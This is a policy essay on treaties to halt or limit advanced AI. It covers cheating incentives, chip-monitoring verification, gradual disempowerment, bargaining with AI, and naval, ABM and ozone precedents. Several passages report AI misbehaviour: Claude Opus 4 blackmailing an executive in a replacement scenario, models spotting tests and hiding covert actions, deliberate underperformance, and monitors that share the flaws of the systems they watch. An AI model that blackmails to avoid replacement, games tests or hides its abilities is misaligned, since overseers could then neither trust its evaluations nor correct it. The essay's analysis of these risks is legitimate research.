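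The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues estimate that they cut it by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a legal training run after four years could produce a model that would have taken 81 times as much computation at the start. A single invention can exceed a year's ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Monitors would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people capable of such research. The research restriction is probably the weakest part of the plan, since a researcher can think of a better algorithm without using a data centre.

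MIRI's proposed treaty would let countries keep their chips, and MIRI recognises that a state could therefore expel the inspectors and quickly start a forbidden training run. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a rogue state might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI chose the more permissive version because people could go on using today's AI and governments would be more likely to accept it. To deal with the shorter breakout time, the plan relies on enforcement, beginning with diplomacy and sanctions and escalating if necessary. That might work against a small country, but it is much less convincing against the United States or China, because the other would have to do most of the enforcing and might resume its own programme instead.

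The draft would also require the leader to give up its lead, which its authors list among the drawbacks. They acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree, but think a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough once leaders understand it. In the invented race game, both states still had an incentive to cheat when the chance of catastrophe was 10%. Whether that chance would be enough in reality depends on whether leaders treat extinction as one more harm to weigh or as something they must avoid almost regardless of what else they give up.

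Critics may also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues concede that it could, but reply that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling a superintelligence.

The halt could last for decades, until researchers had succeeded for several years in making AI pursue the goals people intend. Ending it could bring the commitment problem back. If one state expected to pull ahead as soon as development resumed, it would have reason to judge the safety evidence sufficient, while its rival would have reason to dispute it.

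Delay makes the design less effective. According to the proposal, the design would probably be sufficient if states adopted it soon, but once AI can substantially automate AI research, states would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. That would require more intrusive inspections. This warning has become more pressing since Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" about a quarter of the company's research.

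### How much would cheating improve the odds?

Agreements differ in how much a state gains by being the first to break them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make this the test of whether an agreement is stable. They give the agreement a value of 1, and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. A state keeps its word if

V × (1 − p) × q < 1

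where V is the value of winning the race, p the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win. This table, calculated from their formula, shows how high q can be before the agreement fails.

| Value of winning (V) | Limit on q when p = 10% | Limit on q when p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% |

If two equal states detect cheating at once, the race that follows is roughly even, so q is about 50%. If the limit is below 50%, the agreement fails even with perfect inspection. Aarne and Petrie consider it reasonable to assume that V is no more than 1.5 and p is at least 10%. On those figures, a state would cheat only if its odds of winning were about three to one or better. The assumption about V matters most. They present 1.5 as a balance between two extremes. V would be between 2 and 10 if states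 valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount, and close to 1 if they cared about little beyond keeping what they have. They acknowledge that cheating becomes extremely tempting once V reaches 2.

A shift in power changes q, the chance of winning after cheating. Suppose V is 1.5, p is 10%, and the leader's q rises from 60% to 80% over the life of an agreement. The leader will keep its word at first and later break it. The follower could try to prevent this by offering concessions that make the agreement worth more to the leader, but it would have to keep increasing them as the leader grew stronger.

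*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a second processor that would sit beside every advanced AI chip, sealed in the same tamper-proof case, and monitor everything going in and out. Reports from thousands of chips could be combined into a signed statement that a company had trained a model with less than a given amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount or how the model worked. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign such statements, so it could no longer produce them.

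States could use these devices only to verify what others were doing, or they could have the devices enforce rules, for example by refusing to run a forbidden training job. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, even though enforcement would keep any government from leaving overnight. If the devices enforced the rules and China found a way around the rules, American chips would go on obeying them, and engineers might need months to remove the restrictions while China built up a lead. With verification alone, the United States could respond as soon as it detected the cheating.

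If a few hours of breaking the rules could bring a decisive advantage, even a quick response would come too late. Aarne and Petrie find such a rapid advantage implausible at present. The collapse of a verification agreement could still be very dangerous, because both sides would have huge numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a race.

### Can the stronger state reassure the weaker?

If an agreement can't prevent one state from pulling ahead, that state might still persuade its rivals that they will be safe. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could do this. They use "restraint" to mean not threatening other countries' survival, even if AI made this easy. They see restraint as a way to protect Americans, because a frightened rival might start a war.

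A US promise of restraint faces two difficulties. AI could make the United States so powerful that penalties that seem large today would no longer matter to it. US intentions could also change, either because of an election or because power had changed the people who held it.

These difficulties rule out many of the usual ways to show good faith. Governments often prove they are serious by making a sacrifice up front, but an America that secretly planned to dominate the world would be at least as willing to make one as a peaceful America, since it would gain even more from not being attacked in the meantime. A public promise is not much better, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be strong enough to.

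A more promising option is a penalty that the United States would face only if it broke its word. Patell and Guest suggest that it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States might accept this arrangement indefinitely, because it could use the chips as long as it kept its word. It would still have to keep enough chips abroad for their loss to hurt, and the host would have to act before American forces could take them back.

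Washington could also try to make an attack impossible by training its AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or by building weapons that fire only in response to aggression. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone can yet make AI refuse reliably enough, and a rival would have to be sure Washington had no secret system without the restriction. An AI that refused to plan an attack might still invent something that made one possible while doing ordinary laboratory research, or help build a successor that didn't refuse.

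Smaller measures include giving Congress more say over first strikes and putting people with a record of restraint in charge of secret weapons programmes. None would be enough by itself if a rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. But real governments are much less certain. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that AI can provide such an advantage, a 40% chance that the United States would get it if it can, and a 50% chance that Washington would then use it against them. Together, these put the danger at 10%. If reassurance halved the last figure, the danger would fall to 5%, which might be low enough for them not to risk a nuclear war. They may also expect to catch up eventually, so the promise would only have to last until then.

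This is a good argument for attempting reassurance, but a government's other statements and actions can undercut it. If a president announces that whoever wins SI wins, and tightens chip controls on the day he meets his rival, he gives Chinese leaders reasons to raise the last of those figures.

Leading and lagging states would probably want different guarantees. Aarne and Petrie expect a leading state to prefer promises about how it will use its power, such as a commitment not to undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. Such promises would let it keep developing AI and retain most of the benefits. A lagging state has more reason to want limits on the gap, through caps on computing power, shared access to the best models or a veto over large training runs. If it accepts promises instead and its rival later invents an unforeseen weapon, it will be too weak to negotiate again. It should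 therefore demand limits early, while it still has something to bargain with, but that is also when the leader has most to lose by agreeing.

### Could AI help states keep their word?

AI might make agreements easier as well as more necessary. Researchers in the field of cooperative AI study how AI systems could help people and institutions cooperate, for instance by checking what others do, finding acceptable terms or carrying out promises.

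A human inspector who sees a rival's secrets will remember them, but an AI inspector could examine a laboratory's models and records, report only whether the laboratory had kept to the agreement, and then erase everything else. It could also examine far more material. Verifying that a country isn't developing some unforeseen way to disarm its rivals would mean watching all of its scientific research. Aarne and Petrie point out that this might come closer to being possible if AI systems on monitored chips eventually did most of the research, though it would still be very intrusive.

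The inspector could not report on chips it had never been connected to. It would also struggle to judge what a computation was for, since the same software can guide a drone that delivers parcels or one that drops bombs. A laboratory might also train a model to do badly on the inspector's tests, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

An AI negotiator could search through thousands of combinations of chip quotas, tariffs and inspection rights for one that both sides preferred to no deal. Each government might tell the system in confidence what it would accept, and the system could reveal only whether their positions overlapped. This would help with the first of Fearon's causes of war, private information. But a government that gains by exaggerating to diplomats could do the same with the system, unless the system could check its claims. A better negotiator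 also would not have helped the two states in the ten-year example. They already knew everything about each other, and the equal split they both wanted was obvious, but they had no way to make it last.

AI could deal with that problem more directly by carrying out commitments automatically. Suppose each government puts a computer program in charge of its data centres, and each program can read the other before it acts. Washington's program holds back if Beijing's is an exact copy of it, and races otherwise. If Beijing installs the copy, both hold back, but if it changes even one line so that it can cheat, the programs no longer match and Washington's races. Beijing therefore can't gain by cheating, even in a prisoner's dilemma that the two states play only once.

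The argument is sound, but it assumes things that governments find hardest to establish. Beijing would have to know that the program it had read was the one in charge, that Washington had no other data centres, and that no president could switch the program off. The last condition conflicts with the control motive, because leaders who can't break the promise have given up some control to a machine. Governments that came together because they feared losing control of AI may not want to solve their commitment problem this way.

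Monitored chips offer a compromise, because governments could still change the rules together. In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, a change takes effect only if every major power signs it. Each set of rules expires after a few months, and a majority can renew the old rules if the powers can't agree on new ones. After everyone had agreed to stricter rules, some participants might secretly renew the old ones for a few of their own data centres. To prevent this, the chips would also have to prove which rules they were following.

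Monitored chips could also limit a shift in power before it happened. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading state could install its best model on sealed chips in a rival's territory. The rival could use the model privately but couldn't copy it or remove its safeguards, and the leader couldn't take it back. The rival would then depend less on the leader's future goodwill, though it would still be behind if the leader kept a better model for itself or had many more chips to run models on.

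All of these uses of AI face the same objection, that each side must trust the system before it can create any trust between them. A state that doubts its rival's word will also doubt an AI inspector its rival helped build, and it has some reason to. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of putting subtle weaknesses into encryption standards that others later used.

Aarne and Petrie have several answers to this. The designs could be public, with engineers from both sides justifying every choice. Each side could instead supply its own monitoring processor, and the device would shut down if the two disagreed, so neither country would have to trust the other's processor. Inspectors could also take apart randomly chosen finished devices. If they tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one fake if there were 1,000 fakes, but only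 about a 10% chance if there were 100. That might be enough to stop a state from equipping a secret data centre with altered chips, but not to stop a thief who needed only one altered device to steal a model.

Such devices could take several years to develop, and they would be harder to trust if states waited for a crisis before starting. While two states are roughly equal, each can have its own experts and AI systems search a design for flaws and expect to find about as many as the other. Once one state has much better AI, the other must worry that its rival has found a weakness that only the better AI can detect, and no public design or joint inspection would fully remove that doubt.

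## Does the wish for human control last if AI comes to seem reliable, or too strong to control?

Even if the balance of power between two states stayed steady, their reason for an agreement could change as AI improved. The control motive depends on governments believing that people could lose control of AI and that they can still prevent it. Better AI could weaken either belief.

| What happens to AI | What governments think | What happens to the control motive |
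|---|---|---|
| It becomes reliable | It is reliable | It fades, and other motives have to carry the agreement |
| It passes tests but is still dangerous | It is reliable | It fades while the danger grows |
| It keeps failing in public | It is dangerous | It strengthens |
| It becomes too embedded or too strong to withdraw | It may be dangerous | It remains, but governments can't act on it |

### If AI becomes reliable

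If fifteen years passed without a serious accident, researchers could explain why AI systems do what they do, and the systems always stopped when ordered to, ministers would be right to worry less. But in the invented race game with a prize of 100, if the perceived chance of catastrophe fell from 35% to 5%, the two states would no longer be in a stag hunt and would have no common interest in a deal.

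States might then keep the agreement for other reasons. AI that reliably does what its owner asks is more useful to a hostile owner. Beijing would worry less about an American system escaping human control and more about it obeying an American president. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) similarly argues that if AI remains a tool, what matters is how much the people who control it care about everyone else.

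A treaty that banned only uncontrollable systems would do nothing about this new fear, because both countries' systems would be allowed. A cap on computing power would help with both fears, so governments could keep the cap after their reason for it had changed.

### If AI only seems reliable

Governments judge AI's reliability largely by testing it, and recent models can often distinguish tests from real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to classify about 1,000 transcripts as one or the other. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92.

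Models also behave differently when they think they are being tested. In June 2025 Anthropic put models in a simulated company that was about to replace them, and gave them a chance to blackmail the executive responsible. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test.

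That difference could have had other causes, but OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research published stronger evidence in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also reasoned more often about being in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model recognised the test and more common if it didn't. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising tests. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, concluded that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use.

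This evidence comes from contrived situations, and it doesn't show that the models have secret long-term plans. But it does show how governments could misread the trend. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction f of real cases, recognises a test with probability d, and always behaves well when it does. Testers then see misbehaviour at the rate

f × (1 − d).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of real cases, but recognises half of its tests and behaves well in those. Testers will see it misbehave 2% of the time. If a later model misbehaves in 6% of real cases but recognises 95% of tests, they will see 0.3%. The real rate of misbehaviour has risen by half, while the rate seen in tests has fallen by 85%. If the government then gives the new model more authority, each failure will also do more harm.

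An agreement could make this worse by giving AI systems a reason to hide their abilities. Mohseni considers a case in which people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such a system loses little enough by hiding its ability, and highly capable systems are not too common, it does better by appearing weak whatever its goals are, so concealment would not prove that it was hostile. He cites research in which people got language models to underperform deliberately on tests of ability, though this doesn't show that models would choose to do so. He recommends not basing the decision to halt AI on capability alone. This supports treaty limits on things a model can't hide by answering badly, such as the computing power used to train it.

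### If AI keeps failing in public

Visible AI failures strengthen states' wish for human control, as the escapes from tests in 2026 did on a small scale. Such failures also make winning an AI race less attractive, since an army gains little from a system it can't rely on.

But people can respond to the same failure in different ways. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, stresses that people act on their interpretation of events. For example, customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. If a Chinese AI agent shut down a power grid in Ohio, Americans might demand a treaty or revenge. A treaty would be more likely if similar systems had failed in both countries.

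Repairs can also weaken the motive. If a company fixes the fault and the same accident doesn't happen again, officials may after a few years treat this as evidence that AI is safe. Governments would therefore have to agree soon after an accident on measures that would last once the alarm had passed.

### If people can no longer withdraw it

AI might become strong enough to defeat any attempt to stop it. Dung argues in *The Argument for Near-Term Human Disempowerment Through AI* that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, perhaps by causing its extinction. One of his premises is that if such AI is possible, incentives and coordination failures will lead someone to build it. An effective agreement between states would make this premise false, so his argument is partly a prediction that diplomacy will fail. Once such a system existed, governments might want control more than ever,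 but a treaty could no longer provide it.

A country could also come to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off. If hospitals, power grids and tax offices all relied on it, a week's shutdown might kill more people than the fault it was meant to stop. The government would then have control in name only, unless the country had kept trained staff and manual systems.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the fullest account of this process in 2025, and called it gradual disempowerment. It doesn't require a sudden leap in capability or a machine that turns on its makers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

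1. Governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human work and thought. A state that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content.
2. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at one job after another. Companies and ministries that keep their staff fall behind those that don't, so replacement spreads even where nobody wants it.
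3. People lose influence along with their work. They earn less and make fewer economic decisions, AI produces much of their culture, and a state that runs on AI can be efficient without their participation.
4. Each loss makes the others worse. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to persuade voters and officials to remove the rules that still protect people.
5. Eventually people can't reverse the process. Humans need substantial resources to live well, so losing all influence over how society uses them could even lead to extinction.

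*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, compares this to states that live on oil revenue and so have less reason to look after their citizens. It exaggerates when it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent much of their oil money on public jobs and services, though they give citizens little political power. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Norway's example supports the paper's advice to pass laws before governments lose the incentive to do so.

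*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many AI systems, and not defined by any single event. Washington and Beijing would therefore probably never use their incident channel to warn each other about it. Neither government could easily stop the process alone, because a state that protected human jobs might fall behind its rival. This gives states a strong reason to coordinate, but they would have to agree on how much of their economies and governments to hand over to AI, which goes far beyond what they have discussed.

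### Would people let this happen?

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that might slow it, such as strikes, protests and new political parties. He expects AI to provoke serious social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, and thinks this could change the course of the technology or reverse it. He is probably right that people will resist. But if resistance slowed AI in only one country, its government would come under pressure to catch up, so resistance would work better if it spread to the country's rival too.

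Readers who debated *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong also objected that power would pass to a few people and not to AI, since shareholders would still receive the profits of companies run by AI. One commenter asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues for AI gods. The commenter also asked for a plausible story in which nobody, not even a dictator, ended up in charge, and the replies didn't really provide one. A co-author agreed with much of the criticism, but could still picture serious disempowerment without any single safeguard failing completely. Whether power goes to machines or to a few owners might not matter much to most people, but it matters a great deal for diplomacy, because a ruler who expects to be one of the owners has little reason to prevent either outcome.

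Other critics think the problem would disappear if each AI system reliably did what its user wanted. People would ask what was going to happen, learn that they were losing power, and ask for help preventing it. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that AI which accepted human correction would solve this problem. Such AI would certainly help, but most AI will work for companies and ministries, which may not want to correct it when it benefits them at the public's expense. People also have conflicting wishes. An official might want both to know the truth and to avoid an unpopular decision, and an AI system could satisfy the second wish without disobeying him.

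### Asking AI whether AI is safe

Governments will probably rely on AI to determine which of these situations they are in, because no team of people could read millions of records of what AI agents have done, and AI could find faults that human reviewers would miss. But officials might come to depend on the AI whose reliability they were trying to judge.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how such dependence might grow for one person whose AI system can only give advice. His basic rule is

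reliance next round = (1 − δ) × reliance now + η × (1 − reliance now)

where reliance is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, δ is how quickly it fades, and η is how strongly the adviser's messages build it. If δ is 2% and η is 10%, someone who starts with no reliance reaches 39% after five rounds and 60% after ten, and levels off at about 83%. The person can ignore the advice at any time but does so less and less.

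Oberman then asks when an adviser rewarded with people's approval would do best by making them rely on it. In his worked example, it builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. A laboratory that tested it only in shorter sessions would find nothing wrong, while a ministry might use it for years. An outside limit on how far people follow its advice would reduce the loss, and clearing its memory often enough would remove its incentive to build reliance. Neither would undo decisions people had already made.

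The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own, different plan. A government also differs from a single user because rival departments, courts and journalists can challenge advice that one person would accept. They offer less protection if they all rely on the same few AI systems. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that citizens who let AI form their opinions may become less able to reason independently. It recommends that AI offer several options instead of one, and that people be free not to use it.

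AI monitors create a further problem if they can go wrong in the same way as the systems they watch. Mohseni models a population in which some systems leave resources for people and others keep everything, and systems that keep more spread faster. Suppose the well-behaved systems leave people 20% of their resources, a system that gets caught loses half of what it has, and monitors catch 80% of offenders when all the monitors are sound. If the monitors come from the same population, bad systems die out when they start as less than 50% of the population and take over when they start as more. If monitors catch only 50% of offenders even when all of them are sound, the tipping point falls to 20%. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the population.

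A rival state could usefully provide such monitors. China's evaluators would have no reason to flatter an American laboratory, and if they used different AI systems, they might not share its blind spots. But the evaluators would have a reason to exaggerate the danger to slow the United States down, so American officials would need evidence they could check. Even so, a finding of safety would be more credible if both countries had reached it separately than if only one had.

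### Bargaining with AI

If people can't simply command AI, they may have to bargain with it. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's bargaining model of war to people and AI. He thinks they might fail to agree on a settlement even if both would prefer one to fighting, for several reasons:

- People and AI may disagree about who would win. Tests of AI don't measure its chances in a war, there are no earlier wars to learn from, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may be sure of victory.
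- AI may become much stronger soon after a deal, which creates a commitment problem. An off-switch is hard to bargain over because accepting one would make the AI weaker in every later dispute.
- The two sides may be unable to limit a war. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's civilians and cities, but AI may have neither, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

Goldstein would limit the growth of AI's capabilities and measure them better. He would also encourage trade between people and AI, and either make AI systems citizens of democracies or create a democratic AI state. Some of these measures conflict with the control motive. Property and votes might give AI a reason to keep the peace, but they would also give it power that people might not be able to take back.

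Mohseni asks instead whether a peaceful bargain would leave people better off than they were before AI. For an AI that doesn't care about people, the answer depends on whether it needs them and whether they can harm it. Suppose it could produce 70% as much without them. Cooperation then accounts for 30% of its output, so it would give up at most 30% of the resources in return. If people need 40% to live as well as they did before AI, no such bargain would give them enough. But if AI makes resources so productive that people need only 20%, a bargain might give them enough for as long as AI still depends on them.

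The threat of harm could make up the difference. If people could destroy 15% of what the AI would otherwise produce, it might concede up to 45%. But if its output grew tenfold and the damage people could do stayed the same, the threat would be worth only 1.5%.

Even an AI that needs people might not treat them well. If it had most of the bargaining power, it could offer just enough to keep them working, or no more than they would have if talks failed. Because people would also lose land and energy in a conflict, they could accept such an agreement and still be worse off than if AI had never existed.

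People may halt AI development if they expect worse terms from the AI later, even if both sides could have gained by continuing. A binding promise from the AI would avoid this loss, but it would have to hold even if the AI could later outwit whoever enforced it. Mohseni therefore wants people to build ways of binding AI while they can still stop its development.

He also finds that people lose their leverage if they compete. When AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. By the same logic, if Washington and Beijing competed to supply AI with chips and power, neither would have much leverage over it, but together they might. This would give them a new reason to coordinate, assuming AI could negotiate with each of them separately.

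### What these analyses assume about AI's goals

Goldstein assumes that AI has goals that conflict with people's, can plan around an opponent's decisions, and is roughly as powerful as humanity. He supports the first assumption by pointing out that AI learns its goals indirectly, through training, and that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more power. He accepts that his model wouldn't apply to vastly stronger AI, since people don't bargain with ants. He also doesn't think AI systems would need a government of their own to fight a war, because loosely organised groups can fight civil wars.

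Mohseni assumes less, requiring only that AI act as if it had goals. He makes no claim about what happens inside it. Its goals may match people's perfectly, in which case there is no conflict. But he assumes, without trying to prove it, that as AI becomes more capable, it will need people less and their threats will matter less. His claim that AI would eventually have to be almost perfectly aligned with people also requires that AI want unlimited resources. He concedes that an AI with modest wants might leave people alone.

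Neither analysis shows that today's systems are parties to a bargain in this sense. Many copies of a model working on unrelated tasks may have no common aim to bargain for. Hundreds of agents acted together in the incidents of 2026, but they were working on a task in a test, so their cooperation is weak evidence that AI systems would unite to pursue lasting interests of their own.

### Should people stay in control for good?

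Some people think humans should always control AI. Xi has called for this, and Alexandr Wang's rejection of a "handover" suggests he agrees. Mohseni cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who expects AI to remain subservient however intelligent it becomes, because people will set its goals. The best argument for permanent control is that people who give up authority may never get it back. Some philosophers also hold that a person is not free under a master who could interfere at will, even if the master is kind. On this view, people whom AI merely allowed to prosper would still have lost something important, even if the world were well run.

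Others want human control to last until AI has earned trust. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks it not to undermine human oversight during the current period, and expects to give AI more autonomy as trust grows. This seems sensible, since people give pilots and surgeons more authority as they prove themselves. But tests have to show that an AI deserves more autonomy, which is hard when models can recognise tests. A mistake about powerful AI might also be irreversible, whereas an incompetent surgeon can lose her licence.

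A smaller group defends an eventual transfer of authority to AI. In a 2023 talk, the computer scientist Richard Sutton called succession to AI inevitable and urged people to plan for it. Some supporters argue that AI might govern better than people, or that controlling AI systems forever would be unjust if they can suffer or have interests. Others think that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. Opponents can answer that governing better wouldn't give AI a right to rule, and that people alive today can't consent for those born later.

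### One text, different intentions

Governments with any of these views could sign a treaty stating that "humans shall keep control of advanced AI". At first they would all behave the same way, because almost nobody thinks today's systems are ready to govern.

| What a government intends | While AI still fails often | After ten years of good test results | If AI clearly judges better than ministers |
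|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent control | Keeps control | Keeps control | Keeps control and accepts worse decisions |
| Control until AI earns trust | Keeps control | Lets AI take some decisions alone | Gives it more, if it can still take them back |
| Eventual transfer | Keeps control | Prepares to give AI legal authority | Transfers authority |

After ten years, the second government could let AI run its air defences without human approval and sincerely believe it was keeping the treaty, because people had chosen to trust the system and could still withdraw it. The first government would see this as defection and might have to do the same to avoid falling behind, so one government's change of mind could end human control in both countries.

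The governments could prevent this dispute by deciding now how long human control should last. But a vague agreement is easier to sign, and a government has little reason to argue over systems that may not exist for decades. They could more easily agree on a procedure, under which neither would hand over certain powers to AI until both had examined the evidence and consented. The more cautious government could then veto a handover, and would be most tempted to do so when its rival's AI was better than its own.

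## What happened to earlier agreements when their first motive changed?

The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the New START nuclear treaty all outlasted the circumstances in which governments signed them. Only the Montreal Protocol is still in force.

### The naval treaties, 1922–1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships they could barely afford. In the preamble to the Washington Naval Treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), they said they wanted to keep the peace and reduce "the burdens of competition in armament". They also had unstated motives. President Warren Harding wanted to reassert his leadership at home, according to a U.S. Naval Institute history. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō,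 saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet as well as his own, as The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains.

The treaty capped battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions no country could start building one for ten years. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in return for a ban on new fortifications on most American and British islands in the western Pacific. *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), by the historian Michael Krepon, puts the tonnage given up at 771,000 for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan.

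The race then moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each one but not the number. Negotiators failed to close this gap at Geneva in 1927 but succeeded in London in 1930. Japan accepted about 70% of American strength in smaller warships, but only about 60% in heavy cruisers once the Americans had finished theirs. Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, needed the emperor's help to overcome his admirals' opposition. A gunman shot him soon after the London treaty was approved, and he later died of his wounds.

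By the mid-1930s the original motives had weakened. Politicians who had expected prosperity from cutting naval budgets now saw that building warships could revive an economy. Fleets had also become a measure of national status, so Japan demanded equality. It gave formal notice on 29 December 1934 that it would withdraw from the treaty, according to EBSCO, and its delegates walked out of the next conference in January 1936. A month later rebellious soldiers murdered the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, who had promised to resist naval spending even without a treaty (The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*). In 1937 Japan began building the battleship Yamato, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the old limit.

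Many historians blame the Japanese admirals for the collapse of the naval treaties. The U.S. Naval Institute account also faults American and British leaders, who were confident of winning an arms race and did little to save them. Critics of arms control have long claimed that the treaties left the United States unprepared for war. Henry Stimson, who negotiated the 1930 treaty, blamed Congress and the president instead. His defence is convincing because, according to Arms Control Wonk, as late as 1936 the United States did not plan to reach even the strength the treaties permitted until 1942.

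The Washington Naval Treaty's provision for later conferences helped, since governments used them to limit cruisers. The fixed ratio did the most harm because it gave Japan a permanently inferior rank, which Japanese nationalists could use against any politician who defended the agreement. The treaty also allowed any one of the five powers to end it for all of them by giving notice.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972–2002

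The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 not to defend themselves against most of each other's missiles. Each feared that a good defence would tempt the other to strike first and then shoot down the weakened retaliation. Even a mediocre defence would lead the other side to build more missiles to overcome it. The treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice.

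The promise was easy to keep at first because missile defence didn't work very well. The United States closed its only site in 1976, months after completing it. In 1983 President Reagan announced a programme to develop much better defences, and his officials later argued that the treaty allowed tests of new technologies such as space-based lasers. Congress and American allies objected, and the administration never carried out tests that depended on this interpretation.

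Also in 1983, American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty forbade it. The Soviet government denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar. Because the Americans had found the radar before it was finished, they could safely complain and stay in the treaty.

The collapse of the Soviet Union removed much of the fear that had motivated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A new fear of North Korea replaced it. After North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, American advocates of missile defence argued that a treaty with Moscow should not leave the United States exposed to North Korean missiles. American and Russian negotiators had agreed in 1997 on how to distinguish permitted defences against shorter-range missiles from the defences the treaty restricted, but the Senate never approved the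 change. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

Supporters of the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty point out that no arms race immediately followed. In May 2002 the United States and Russia had agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. Critics point to 2018, when Vladimir Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons and called them a response to the withdrawal. Putin would have had reasons to say this whatever his motive for building them. But Russia was poor in 2002, so the lack of an immediate reaction doesn't show that the withdrawal was harmless.

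The treaty survived a serious violation with the help of satellites and a joint commission for complaints. It later failed because it covered only two countries, and the United States could not easily revise it once a third country became the main worry.

### The Montreal Protocol, from 1987

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Most of the damage came from CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Under the original text, richer countries had to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

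After governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, scientists linked CFCs to the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and companies developed substitutes that made phasing out CFCs look cheaper. In 1990 governments agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved their deadline to 1996. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to pay their costs.

The motive then changed from protecting ozone to slowing climate change. Many of the substitutes were HFCs, which don't harm ozone but warm the climate. In Kigali in 2016, governments agreed to reduce HFCs by more than 80% over about thirty years. They used the ozone treaty largely because it already had expert panels, a fund, and officials in nearly every country who knew how to control such chemicals.

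The protocol has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Using air measurements from South Korea and Japan, they traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Six years is a long time to miss a violation, but the delay did limited damage because the ozone layer changes slowly.

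Scholars disagree about why the Montreal Protocol worked. Its chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, stressed science and diplomacy. The economist Scott Barrett gives much of the credit to the ban on trading controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that, by the American government's estimates, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. DuPont, the largest producer, dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986, and sceptics think it expected to profit from substitutes.

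All of these may have contributed, but if Sunstein's point is the main one, the protocol is a poor guide to agreements on AI, because a country that gains by holding back alone has little temptation to cheat.

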